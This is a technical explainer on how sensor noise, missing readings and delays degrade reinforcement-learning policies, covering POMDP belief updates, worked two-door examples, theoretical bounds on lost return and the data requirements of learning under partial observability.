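# How noisy and missing observations degrade reinforcement-learning policies

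## Hidden states, noisy sensors and missing readings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent receives some information about the environment, picks an action and then gets a reward, a number that scores the result. Real sensors can leave this information incomplete or wrong, although introductory accounts usually assume it is complete and correct. For example, a roadside detector may miss a car, a thermometer may come loose from a patient's skin, or a robot's position estimate may fluctuate by a few centimetres. Agents that learn from such readings, or act on them, usually collect less reward.

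The loss can have several causes. The readings may no longer contain the information a good decision requires, in which case no agent could do better with them. Bad readings may also disrupt learning, so that the agent ends up with a poor policy when it could have learned a better one. Or the agent may have learned well, but for a sensor that behaves differently from the one it now has. All three can produce the same low score, so telling them apart takes some theory and carefully designed experiments.

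### States, returns and Q-values

The state of an environment is a description complete enough to determine, together with the agent's action, how likely each outcome is. In cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and rate of turn. Once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state and reward. This is called the Markov property. An environment with this property, whose state the agent can always see, is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a).

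A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Policies compete on their return, the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives three steps later counts for 0.9³, or about 73%, of its full value. As Kaelbling, Littman and Moore point out in *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), the agent observes the reward and next state after each action but isn't told which action would have been best in the long run, so it has to learn that from experience.

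Many algorithms do so by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action there and follows its policy afterwards. Q-learning, a classic method, starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step. Chasalow, Wu and Murphy (2025), in *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL*, give the rule in its usual form:

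Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the best estimate in the next state is 10. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which exceeds the current estimate by 5. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, to 5.5.

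The difference inside the brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and the whole step is a TD update. Most of the target in this example, 9 out of 10, comes from another estimate rather than from a reward the agent has received. Learning an estimate from another estimate is called bootstrapping. The update uses both s and s′, so an agent that misreads s will correct the wrong entry, and one that misreads s′ will use the wrong target. Either error can leave the Q-values oscillating. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, but the update has the same structure.

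### When the observation is not the state

An observation is what the agent receives at each step, and in an MDP it is the state itself. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) as an MDP with an added set of possible observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of receiving observation o after action a has led to state s′. The states still determine transitions and rewards as they do in an MDP, but the agent cannot observe them directly.

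Adding random noise to the observations of an MDP produces a POMDP, as Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) explain in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*. This is because the noisy observation lacks the Markov property, meaning that earlier observations still help to predict what comes next. If ten readings put a cart near the centre of its track and the eleventh puts it 30 centimetres to the right, someone who saw only the eleventh would think the cart was well off centre, while someone who saw all eleven would suspect a bad reading.

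Noise on the actions works differently. Let the agent choose action a, and let a faulty motor carry out some other action ã with probability ρ(ã | a). Bordne and Biedenkapp write the resulting transition probabilities as

P′(s′ | s, a) = ∫ P(s′ | s, ã) ρ(ã | a) dã

which is an average of the old probabilities, weighted by how often each action really occurs. If a robot told to go left goes right one time in ten, then "left" now means nine parts left and one part right. The best achievable return may well drop. But the agent still sees where it ended up, so the problem remains an MDP and the same algorithms apply. This holds as long as the error depends only on the action just chosen. A motor that jams and stays jammed would carry something hidden from one step to the next, and the agent would be back in a POMDP.

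What should an agent do when it cannot see the state? The simplest option is a memoryless policy, which picks the action from the current observation alone. For a robot in an office building, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra observe, that amounts to doing the same thing in every corridor that looks the same (the technical term for such lookalike states is aliasing). The better option is to keep a belief: a probability for each possible state, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

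b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over s moves the old belief forward through the transition function. The factor O then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely and less to the others, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

A small corridor in the same paper illustrates both parts. It has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts on one of those three with equal probability. It tries to move east, which succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief over the four squares, from west to east, becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it tries again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, although both observations were the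 same.

A correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that bears on the present state, so a policy that acts on beliefs can be as good as any other. However, updating the belief requires T and O, and a Q-learning agent starts with neither. Even when both are known, finding the optimal policy for a POMDP is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every case. Practical agents therefore approximate, for example with a network that retains some memory of recent observations, or they act on the latest observation alone.

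### The two-door example

A prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, left or right, and it does not move. A sensor indicates the correct door with probability 0.8, and its errors are independent across readings. The agent can take several readings before it opens a door. This is a simplified variant of the "tiger problem" of Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85.

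Before any reading, the belief that the prize is on the left is 0.5. Suppose the sensor names the left door. It does so with probability 0.8 if the prize is there and 0.2 if it is not, so the new belief is

(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

If another reading also indicates the left door, the belief rises to (0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 ÷ 0.68, or about 0.94. If it indicates the right door instead, the belief returns to its starting value, (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5.

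Each "left" multiplies the odds in favour of the left door by four, and each "right" divides them by four. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so an agent needs only enough memory for a running tally. The tiger problem has the same structure. With its original payoffs, the best long-run plan is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. When Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra lowered the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead rose from two to five, which shows that a noisier sensor can require more memory as well as more listening.

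The example also shows numerically how the readings violate the Markov property. If an agent's latest reading was "left", the probability that its next reading will be "left" is 0.68 if it has no earlier reading, about 0.76 if its only earlier reading was "left", and 0.5 if its only earlier reading was "right". A memoryless policy has to treat all three cases alike.

### Forms of corruption

Corruption, in what follows, means any process that makes the observation differ from the intended reading. It covers noise, which is a wrong value that looks like a valid reading, and missing readings. The engineering literature on sensor faults has finer catalogues. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark for systems that estimate one quantity from sensors measuring others, gives formulas for ten failure modes. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement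 Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, fed simulated robots white noise, sustained steps, brief impulses and two kinds of repeating wave. The forms that matter most for the experiments are these:

| Form | What arrives when the true reading is x | What further readings can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | x + ε, with a fresh random ε each time | Averaging n readings of a steady quantity shrinks the typical error by a factor of √n |
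| Constant offset | x + c | Averaging leaves c untouched |
| Periodic error | x + w(t), where w repeats | Much of x, if the agent can tell where in the cycle it is |
| Flagged missing reading | A marker meaning "no reading" | Later readings fill the gap, if the state changes slowly |
| Unflagged missing reading | A default value, often 0 | Depends on whether the default stands out from real values |
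| Persistent failure | The same stuck value, or nothing, step after step | Nothing from that sensor while the failure lasts |

A constant sensor offset doesn't remove any information. If a sensor always places a cart five centimetres too far to the right, an agent that trains with the offset can learn to allow for it, and its problem is still an MDP. An offset that appears after training causes errors, because a policy that used to centre the cart will now park it five centimetres off centre. Offsets that change from one episode to the next are worse still, since the agent has to infer the current one. It also has to do this with slow drift, where the offset grows over time.

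Flagging missing readings keeps an agent from mistaking filled-in values for evidence. Suppose the two-door sensor drops out in 30% of readings, regardless of where the prize is, and the software fills each gap with "left". The agent then receives "left" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86 when the prize is on the left, and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44 when it is on the right. Starting from 0.5, the correct belief that the prize is on the left after one "left" is only 0.66, but an agent that treats every "left" as a genuine reading will put it at 0.8. With a flag, the agent could ignore the gaps and treat the genuine readings as 80% accurate.

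Liu and Ma (2025), in *Navigating Data Corruption in Machine Learning*, studied unflagged missing readings in simulated traffic control. Their agent sets the lights at a junction from a long list of road cells, each marked occupied or empty. When the detector misses a vehicle, its cell is marked empty, and nothing in the list shows which entries are wrong. In principle, a separate program could detect and flag such faults, but how well that works depends on the fault. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, ran eight anomaly detectors on the recorded flights of an agent landing a simulated spacecraft. Several detected perturbed observations reliably, but delayed observations remained hard to detect.

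The belief calculations above assume that each reading errs independently, and persistent failures break that assumption. *Tureis* (2026), a system for coping with sensor faults in smart homes, distinguishes faults that shut a sensor down from faults in which it keeps sending wrong data, as a stuck sensor does. If the two-door sensor gives one reading, which may be wrong, and then repeats it forever, a second "left" adds no information and the belief should stay at 0.8. An agent that still assumes independent errors will raise its belief to 0.94 and then 0.98, though it has evidence from only one reading.

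### Why readings go missing

For missing readings the cause matters as much as the form. The statistician Donald Rubin sorted the causes into three classes in 1976, and Wendland, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-MDPs*, carry them over to POMDPs in which every feature of the state arrives either correct or flagged as missing. They illustrate the classes with a doctor who monitors a patient's temperature and heart rate:

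- Readings are *missing completely at random* when the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the state. A loosely attached thermometer that cuts out now and then is an example.
- They are *missing at random* when the chance of a gap depends only on values that the agent does observe. This happens if a monitor records heart rate less often whenever the thermometer shows a normal temperature. (The name is unfortunate, since such gaps can follow a strict rule.)
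- They are *missing not at random* when the chance of a gap depends on values the agent cannot see, often the missing value itself, as with a thermometer that fails at high temperatures.

This distinction determines whether a missing reading is itself evidence. If the two-door sensor fails to report with the same probability m wherever the prize is, m cancels out of Bayes' rule and a missing reading leaves the belief at 0.5. If the sensor instead fails 40% of the time when the prize is on the left and 10% of the time when it is on the right, a missing reading raises the belief in the left door from 0.5 to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. That is the same increase that an actual reading produces in the original example, so an agent that ignores missing readings loses useful information.

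Wendland and colleagues prove that the cancellation holds whenever readings are missing completely at random or missing at random, so the agent can update its belief without knowing the exact probabilities of a gap. They note that choosing a good policy still requires those probabilities, because they determine how much the agent can expect to find out later. For example, whether to wait for another reading depends on how likely one is to arrive.

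Methods for handling gaps often make the convenient assumption that readings are missing completely at random or at random. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations* (Wang et al., 2019) makes this assumption, which excludes the thermometer that fails in a fever. Chasalow and colleagues apply Rubin's classes within a single time step and note that gaps may also depend on a longer history of states, actions and rewards. A sensor whose battery runs down with use would be one example.

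### Crossing training with testing

An experimenter can switch corruption on or off separately during training and testing, which gives four combinations. "Clean" means only that the corruption under study is off, and the environment may still be random in other ways.

The baseline is a policy trained and tested on clean observations. Testing the same policy on corrupted observations measures how fragile it is. Because the policy learned from clean observations, a failure of learning cannot explain the drop in performance. The corrupted readings may lack the necessary information, or the policy may make poor use of the information they still contain. For example, an agent trained on a perfect two-door sensor would open a door after one reading. With the 0.8 sensor, it would still do so and be wrong one time in five, even though it could have taken a second reading.

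An agent that is both trained and tested with corruption can adapt to it. If it still scores below the baseline, the cause may be lost information, a breakdown in learning, or both. Lost information can account for no more than the gap between the baseline and the best score that any agent reaches under these conditions. Comparing the results with those from clean training and corrupted testing also shows whether training with the corruption helped. The corruption in training can differ from the corruption in testing. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) describes tests in which agents learned from randomly corrupted recordings and then faced perturbed observations. A method designed for perturbations at test time failed in these tests because its training data was damaged.

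When an agent trains on corrupted observations but is tested on clean ones, it has full information at test time, so any remaining shortfall comes from training. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, apply this reasoning to a different kind of learner, language-model agents that write down reusable skills from experience. On held-out tasks, agents that had learned from noisy experience kept only 25.5% to 42.1% of the improvement from clean learning, depending on the type of noise. In one further test, agents that had learned under the same noise used at evaluation did no better than agents that had learned from clean experience.

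When a reinforcement-learning policy performs poorly because of its training, the agent may have learned well for different conditions or failed to learn properly at all. An agent trained with the 0.8 sensor may have learned to wait for two matching readings, so it will keep taking an unnecessary second reading when given a perfect sensor. An agent that failed to learn accurate Q-values may open doors more or less at random and do badly under any conditions. Testing both agents with the 0.8 sensor distinguishes them, because only the first will do well.

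Comparing these combinations shows the effect of where corruption occurs only if the amount of corruption stays fixed. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports all three noisy combinations for agents playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards. But the noise had a scale of 0.2 when it was present throughout, 0.05 when it was only in training and 0.02 when it was only in testing, so the effect of its placement can't be separated from the effect of its strength. Glossop and colleagues avoided this problem in part of their study by training policies at a range of noise levels and testing each one at a range of levels, which expands the four combinations into a full grid.

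## How much return corruption costs in theory

### The loss a perfect agent must bear

Suppose that in the two-door example the agent gains 1 for opening the right door, loses 3 for opening the wrong one and gets 0 if it declines to open either. If it believes with probability p that the prize is behind a certain door, opening that door is worth on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

which is positive only when p is above 0.75. Without any reading, p is 0.5 and a guess would lose 1 on average, so the agent should decline.

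With a perfect sensor, the agent earns 1 every time. Suppose the sensor loses 40% of its readings at random and flags each loss. The agent opens the correct door when a reading arrives and declines when none does, so its best return is 0.6. Now suppose the software instead replaces the lost readings with a door picked at random. Half of these replacements are correct, so the sensor indicates the correct door with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, like the sensor in the original example. An agent that follows it earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2.

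A second free reading raises the return in both cases. With flagged gaps, both readings are missing 16% of the time, so the return is 0.84. With random replacements, the two readings agree on the correct door with probability 0.64 and on the wrong door with probability 0.04. Otherwise they disagree and the agent declines, so its return is 0.64 − 3 × 0.04 = 0.52.

An unflagged default falls between the two. If the software fills every gap with "left", then "right" is always a genuine reading, but a single "left" gives a belief of only 0.71, which is too low to act on.

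| What happens to 40% of readings | Best return, one reading | Best return, two readings | Two readings, acting on the second alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing and flagged | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| Missing, shown as "left" | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.3 |
| Replaced by a random door | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.2 |

Noise can reduce return more than flagged gaps at the same rate. It can never reduce return less if the noise consists of random replacements, because an agent with flagged gaps could fill each one with a random value and reproduce the noisy sensor's readings. This is an example of Blackwell dominance. *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing* (2017) explains that one sensor dominates another if sending its readings through a noisy channel produces the other's readings. *New Sufficient Conditions for Lower Bounding the Optimal Policy of a POMDP* (2018) uses this relation to compare the best rewards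 in two POMDPs that differ only in their sensors, without solving either. Many pairs of sensors can't be ranked this way, for example when one is more accurate in the middle of its range and the other at the ends.

With a single reading, flagged gaps are strictly better than noise only if the agent can decline to open a door and the penalty for a wrong door exceeds the reward for a right one. If the agent had to open a door, it would have to guess whenever the reading was missing, and its return would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, the same as with noise. If the penalty were only 1, both sensors would allow a return of 0.6. With two readings, flags help even without these conditions. An agent that must open a door earns 0.68 with flagged gaps and 0.2 with noise, because it can rely on the other reading when one is missing but must guess when two noisy readings conflict.

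For longer problems, the same comparison uses optimal returns. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019) defines the value of a source of information as the best return with it minus the best return without it. Since perfect sensing turns a POMDP back into an MDP, the loss that even a perfect agent must bear is

unavoidable loss = best return in the MDP − best return in the POMDP

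For one reading in the two-door example, that is 0.4 with flagged gaps and 0.8 with random replacements.

This loss need not grow smoothly with the amount of corruption. With one noisy reading, it reaches its maximum of 1 once the software replaces half of the readings, because the sensor's accuracy is then no better than the break-even value of 0.75. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, prove a similar result for delayed readings. They construct a problem in which a delay of d steps does not reduce the return, because the agent learns the state just in time for the only decision that matters. With a delay of d + 1 steps, it has to guess between two actions and is wrong half the time. They also show that when transitions are deterministic, delay alone does not reduce the return, since the agent can work out the present state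 from an old one and the actions it has taken since.

### What ignoring history costs

The last column of the table shows the return of an agent that has had two readings but uses a memoryless policy. Using both readings would raise its return by 0.24 with flagged gaps and by 0.32 with random replacements.

The loss can be much larger. In the four-square corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues, the third square is the goal and the other three look identical. If every move succeeds, a memoryless robot that always goes east never reaches the goal from the eastern end, and one that always goes west never reaches it from either of the two western squares. A robot with memory can go east twice and then west, reaching the goal from any start in at most three moves.

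A memoryless robot could also reach the goal eventually by tossing a coin at each step. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) discusses how, for agents with limited memory, a random policy can do better than any deterministic one, and a policy that changes over time can do better than any fixed one. Randomising does not help an agent that remembers everything.

In other problems, a memoryless policy does almost as well as one with memory. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, calculates the exact loss from having no memory for a controller meant to keep a quantity v near zero. The controller observes v and can push it, but a hidden quantity z also pushes it. The cost is the square of v plus the square of the control force. With the default settings, the best controller of any kind has a cost of 0.1989. It estimates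 z from the history with a Kalman filter, the exact belief update for such systems. The best memoryless controller has a cost of 0.2196, or 10.4% more.

These figures describe the best memoryless policy, which an agent may fail to find. Finding it is NP-hard even with a complete model of the environment, as Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) note in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* This means no known algorithm can find this policy efficiently in every case.

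### A fixed policy whose sensors fail

The best returns above assume an agent that knows how its sensor fails. A policy trained with working sensors lacks this knowledge and may react badly when one cuts out. *When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis et al., 2026) proves an upper bound on the resulting loss of return.

In their model, the policy receives a list of readings h₁(s), …, h_d(s), and a failed sensor's reading becomes 0. Each sensor switches at random between working and failed, with fixed probabilities of failing and recovering at each step. Sensors that share a component, such as a power line, can also fail as a group. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

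- Reading i never exceeds some size Bᵢ.
- The policy is smooth. If the readings change by a total of x, the distribution of its actions shifts by at most L_π × x, where the shift is the average distance that probability has to move.
- The Q-values are smooth in the action, so changing an action by y changes its Q-value by at most L_Q × y.
- The state and the pattern of failures together settle into a stable long-run distribution. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps before the starting conditions stop mattering.
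- In that long run, which sensors are down is independent of the state.

The derivation starts with a single step. Take the action that the policy would choose with all its readings and the action that it chooses with some of them set to 0, and evaluate both with the Q-values of the policy under working sensors. By the two smoothness assumptions, the difference in Q-value is at most

L_Q × (shift in actions) ≤ L_Q × L_π × (sum of |hᵢ(s)| over the failed sensors)

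Now take the average over time. If sensor i is down for a fraction dᵢ of the time and its reading has average size h̄ᵢ, independence means that it contributes dᵢ × h̄ᵢ to the average sum. The discounted total over all steps multiplies this by 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which gives

expected loss ≤ L_Q × L_π × (d₁h̄₁ + … + d_d h̄_d) ÷ (1 − γ)

For example, suppose L_Q is 2, L_π is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, and the agent has one sensor with readings of average size 0.8. If the sensor is down 10% of the time, the expected loss is at most 2 × 0.5 × 0.08 ÷ 0.01 = 8. Doubling either the downtime or the policy's sensitivity doubles the bound. The first steps of the argument also work for noise if the average size of the error replaces dᵢh̄ᵢ.

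How long each outage lasts makes no difference to this bound on the average. It does affect how far a single run can stray from the average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss exceeds its mean by no more than

C × min{ √(2τ ln(2/δ) ÷ (1 − γ²)) + (4/3) τ ln(2/δ), 1 ÷ (1 − γ) }

where C = L_Q × L_π × (B₁ + … + B_d) is the largest possible loss at one step. Longer outages increase τ. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues estimate its size from the failure process as ln 4 divided by the sum of the failure and recovery probabilities, using whichever sum is smaller if sensors also fail in groups.

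Two sensors that are each down 10% of the time can have different bounds if their outages differ in length. The first fails with probability 0.1 per step and recovers with probability 0.9, so its outages last about one step and τ is about 1.4. The second fails with probability 0.01 and recovers with probability 0.09, so its outages last about 11 steps and τ is about 14. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the deviation term for the first sensor is about 30 × C. For the second, the first expression in the braces is about 140, which exceeds the cap of 100, so the bound allows for the worst possible loss at every step. Brief outages tend to average out within a run, but long ones may leave an unlucky run without the sensor for most of its important steps.

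Long outages also make the independence assumption less plausible. The step-by-step differences add up to the true expected loss only along the path the agent follows with its failing sensors, and a long outage affects that path. A walking robot that loses a joint sensor for 11 steps may already be falling over by the last of them, so its state depends on whether the sensor is down. The assumption holds if each step's failures are independent of earlier ones.

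The theorem is also of little use for predicting how bad a particular failure will be. L_Q and L_π are usually unknown for a trained network, and a policy that switches abruptly between actions has no finite L_π. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so a large value doesn't show that the loss will be large.

The bound's most important limitation is that it keeps the policy fixed. It does not estimate how much return the agent could recover by retraining with the failures present, which Vogt-Lowell and colleagues test only in their experiments. It also does not compare the policy with the best one for failing sensors, so it cannot separate the loss caused by missing information from the loss caused by using the remaining readings badly.

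### When a short window of observations is enough

An agent could avoid some of these losses by acting on its whole history, but the history grows with every step, so a common compromise is to keep only the last few observations and actions. According to Sinha and Mahajan, a summary of the history loses nothing if it predicts both the next reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. The belief meets both conditions, but a finite window generally doesn't, so relying on one can reduce the return.

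*Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (Kara and Yüksel, 2021) analyzes the loss of return in terms of filter stability, which describes how quickly a belief stops depending on its starting point. For example, two observers might see the same window of N steps. The first starts with the correct belief, based on everything that happened before the window, and the second starts with a fixed guess that ignores this history. Both update by Bayes' rule. If they end up with nearly the same belief, the earlier history hardly matters.

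Let L_t be the expected distance between their final beliefs for a window that begins at step t, under whichever policy makes that distance largest. Kara and Yüksel prove that the best policy for the windowed problem has an expected extra cost of at most

(2 c_max ÷ (1 − γ)) × (L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …)

where c_max is the largest cost of a single step. If L_t never exceeds L, this is at most 2 c_max L ÷ (1 − γ)². They also prove that Q-learning on windows converges to such a policy under suitable conditions. The fixed guess is then the long-run distribution of states during exploration.

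The effect of an initial belief can fade in two main ways. The state may change so randomly that old information about it soon becomes worthless, or the readings may be informative enough to correct a wrong initial belief. The two-door example works in the second way. The prize never moves, but the readings gradually correct a wrong initial belief, unless the observer was completely certain of the wrong door.

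If neither happens, a window can fail badly. Suppose the two-door sensor works once and then stops returning readings. An agent with full memory can still act on that one reading a hundred steps later, but an agent with a ten-step window has lost it. The same problem occurs whenever an outage lasts longer than the window and the last reading before it is still useful.

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, give a simple sufficient condition for filter stability. Suppose every state can follow every other with probability at least α, whatever the action, and every observation can occur in every state with probability at least β. With S states, each step then shrinks the distance between the two observers' beliefs by a factor of at least 1 − ρ, where ρ = Sαβ. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a window of m observations, their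 algorithm returns a policy whose loss is at most

3ε ÷ (1 − γ)² + 4(1 − ρ)^(m−1) ÷ (1 − γ)²

The first term comes from estimating a model with finite data. The second comes from the window itself, so collecting more data does not remove it.

The guarantee can be very pessimistic. Jordan and Kamgarpour test their algorithm on a problem with two hidden states, which switch with probability 0.05 per step. The agent can bet on the current state or probe it without penalty, and a probe reveals the state with probability 0.95. With a short window, the best plan is to probe once, bet on the result for m steps, and then probe again. ρ is only 2 × 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.0025. With γ = 0.9, the window would need about 1,200 observations before the second term fell below the largest possible loss. In the simulations, the best return rose as the window grew from one observation to five, and with enough data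 the algorithm approached the best return for each length.

The condition isn't necessary either. With a perfect sensor, a window of one observation is enough, but the condition fails because most observations are impossible in most states.

Other results relax the conditions or tighten the bounds. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2024) measures the distance between beliefs using how far apart the states are, so confusing two neighbouring positions counts for less than confusing two distant ones. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025) shows that under uniform filter stability the window error shrinks exponentially with the window's length, and it bounds the worst case as well as the average.

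*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simulation. An agent crosses a 49-cell grid to reach a goal but sees only one of five labels, such as "edge" or "near-hazard". Longer histories improved its performance. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to value estimates from neural networks.

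All of these results compare a window with the full history of the same corrupted readings, not with clean observations. If the sensor is dead and the state changes at random, a short window loses almost nothing, because the full history contains almost nothing useful. The agent may still get far less return than it would with a working sensor.

### How much more data learning takes

A longer window reduces the loss from forgetting but gives the agent more situations to learn about. In the probing problem, with two observations and three actions, there are 2 possible windows of length one and 2⁵ × 3⁴ = 2,592 of length five. Kara and Yüksel note that the amount of data Q-learning needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the window's length. The data requirement in Jordan and Kamgarpour's bound also grows exponentially with window length. For a fixed window, it grows only as 1 ÷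 ε², where ε is the estimation error, so halving the error takes about four times as much data, as in an ordinary MDP.

Without further assumptions, hidden states can make learning infeasible. Liu and colleagues describe a problem that works like a combination lock. At each step, only one action keeps the lock in a "good" state, and any other moves it to a "bad" state for the rest of the episode. The two states look identical until the last step, when the agent gets a reward of 1 if the lock is still good. With ten choices among four actions, there are more than a million combinations, and the agent can only try them one at a time. If it could see the state, it would learn of each mistake immediately and find the combination after at most 30 failed episodes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of how much data learning requires, explains that researchers have therefore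 concentrated on classes of POMDPs whose observations contain enough information about the state.

One such class is the weakly revealing POMDPs of Liu and colleagues. Write the observation probabilities as a matrix 𝕆 with one column for each state. The POMDP is α-weakly revealing if

‖𝕆x‖ ≥ α‖x‖ for every vector x

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. (This α is unrelated to the transition probability above.) In words, any change in the probabilities of the states must produce a change at least α times as large in the probabilities of the observations. A single observation may reveal very little, as long as many of them together would distinguish any two mixtures of states.

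In the two-door example with 40% random replacements, moving the prize from left to right changes the probability of each reading by 0.6, so α is 0.6. With 40% flagged gaps, α is also 0.6, because the probability of "missing" stays the same and the probabilities of the other two readings again change by 0.6. The two sensors are equally revealing by this measure, but their best returns from one reading are 0.2 and 0.6 respectively. The condition concerns how hard a problem is to learn, not how much an agent can earn once it has learned.

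For weakly revealing POMDPs, Liu and colleagues prove that an agent can find a nearly optimal policy with an amount of data polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the episode length and 1/α. Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and acts on the most optimistic of them. They also prove that some dependence on 1/α is unavoidable. The guarantee weakens as noise makes the states harder to tell apart and α approaches zero, and it no longer applies when a dead sensor makes α zero.

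If there are more states than observations, a single observation can never satisfy the condition. The agent can then use sequences of m observations, as a robot in the corridor does when it moves and checks whether it has reached the goal. The amount of data needed then includes a factor that grows exponentially with m, and Liu and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this in general.

Observable POMDPs satisfy a nearly identical condition that sums absolute differences in probability instead of using ordinary vector length. Liu and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent up to factors that depend on the numbers of states and observations. They credit Golowich and colleagues with a planning algorithm for observable POMDPs whose running time grows slightly faster than a polynomial. The algorithm computes a policy from a known model, so the result doesn't show how much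 data an agent needs when the model is unknown.

Chen and colleagues obtain more specific results for missing readings. In their model, each reading gives the exact state and reward, or both are missing and the agent is told so. Readings go missing completely at random and independently of one another. The results bound the agent's regret, its total shortfall over K episodes compared with the best policy that faces the same missing readings. An agent with no regret can therefore still earn much less than it would with clean observations.

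If each reading arrives with probability at least λ, their first bound is proportional to

⌈1 ÷ (−ln(1 − λ²))⌉ × √(H³S²AK)

where H is the episode length, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The λ² appears because the agent learns about a transition only when it sees both the state before it and the state after it. When 90% of readings arrive, the first factor is 1. It rises to 3 when 60% arrive, and to 100 when only 10% do. Since regret grows with the square root of K, the number of episodes that guarantees a given average shortfall grows with the square of this factor, so it is 9 times as large at 60% as at 90%.

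A second bound grows more slowly with the number of states, in line with the best possible rate for ordinary MDPs. It applies only when the fraction of readings that arrive exceeds 1 − 1/A, where A is the number of actions. With five actions, for example, more than 80% of readings must arrive. Chen and colleagues conjecture that learning requires a different strategy below this threshold.

For delays of at most D steps, the proven upper bound on regret grows as D to the power 5/2. Any algorithm's regret must grow at least as fast as √D on some problems. Delayed readings need this separate analysis because each one shows a past state and so doesn't meet the weakly revealing condition.

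The guarantees from Chen and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues bound the amount of data needed, but not the amount of computation. With missing readings, the planning step may have to consider every possible sequence of actions in an episode. The algorithm for weakly revealing POMDPs has to search over whole models of the environment, and a direct implementation would take exponential time. In practice, agents usually rely on methods that need less computation, such as Q-learning, to which these guarantees do not apply.

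## How corruption distorts value estimates in theory

### What the value of an observation means

In an MDP, a state's value under a given policy is the average return that follows from it. An observation has no such number of its own, because several hidden states may lie behind it. In 1994 Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proposed using an average over those states:

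V(o) = Σₛ P(s | o) V(s)

Here P(s | o) is the long-run probability that the environment is in state s when the agent receives observation o. By Bayes' rule, it depends on how often s produces o and on how often the current policy visits s.

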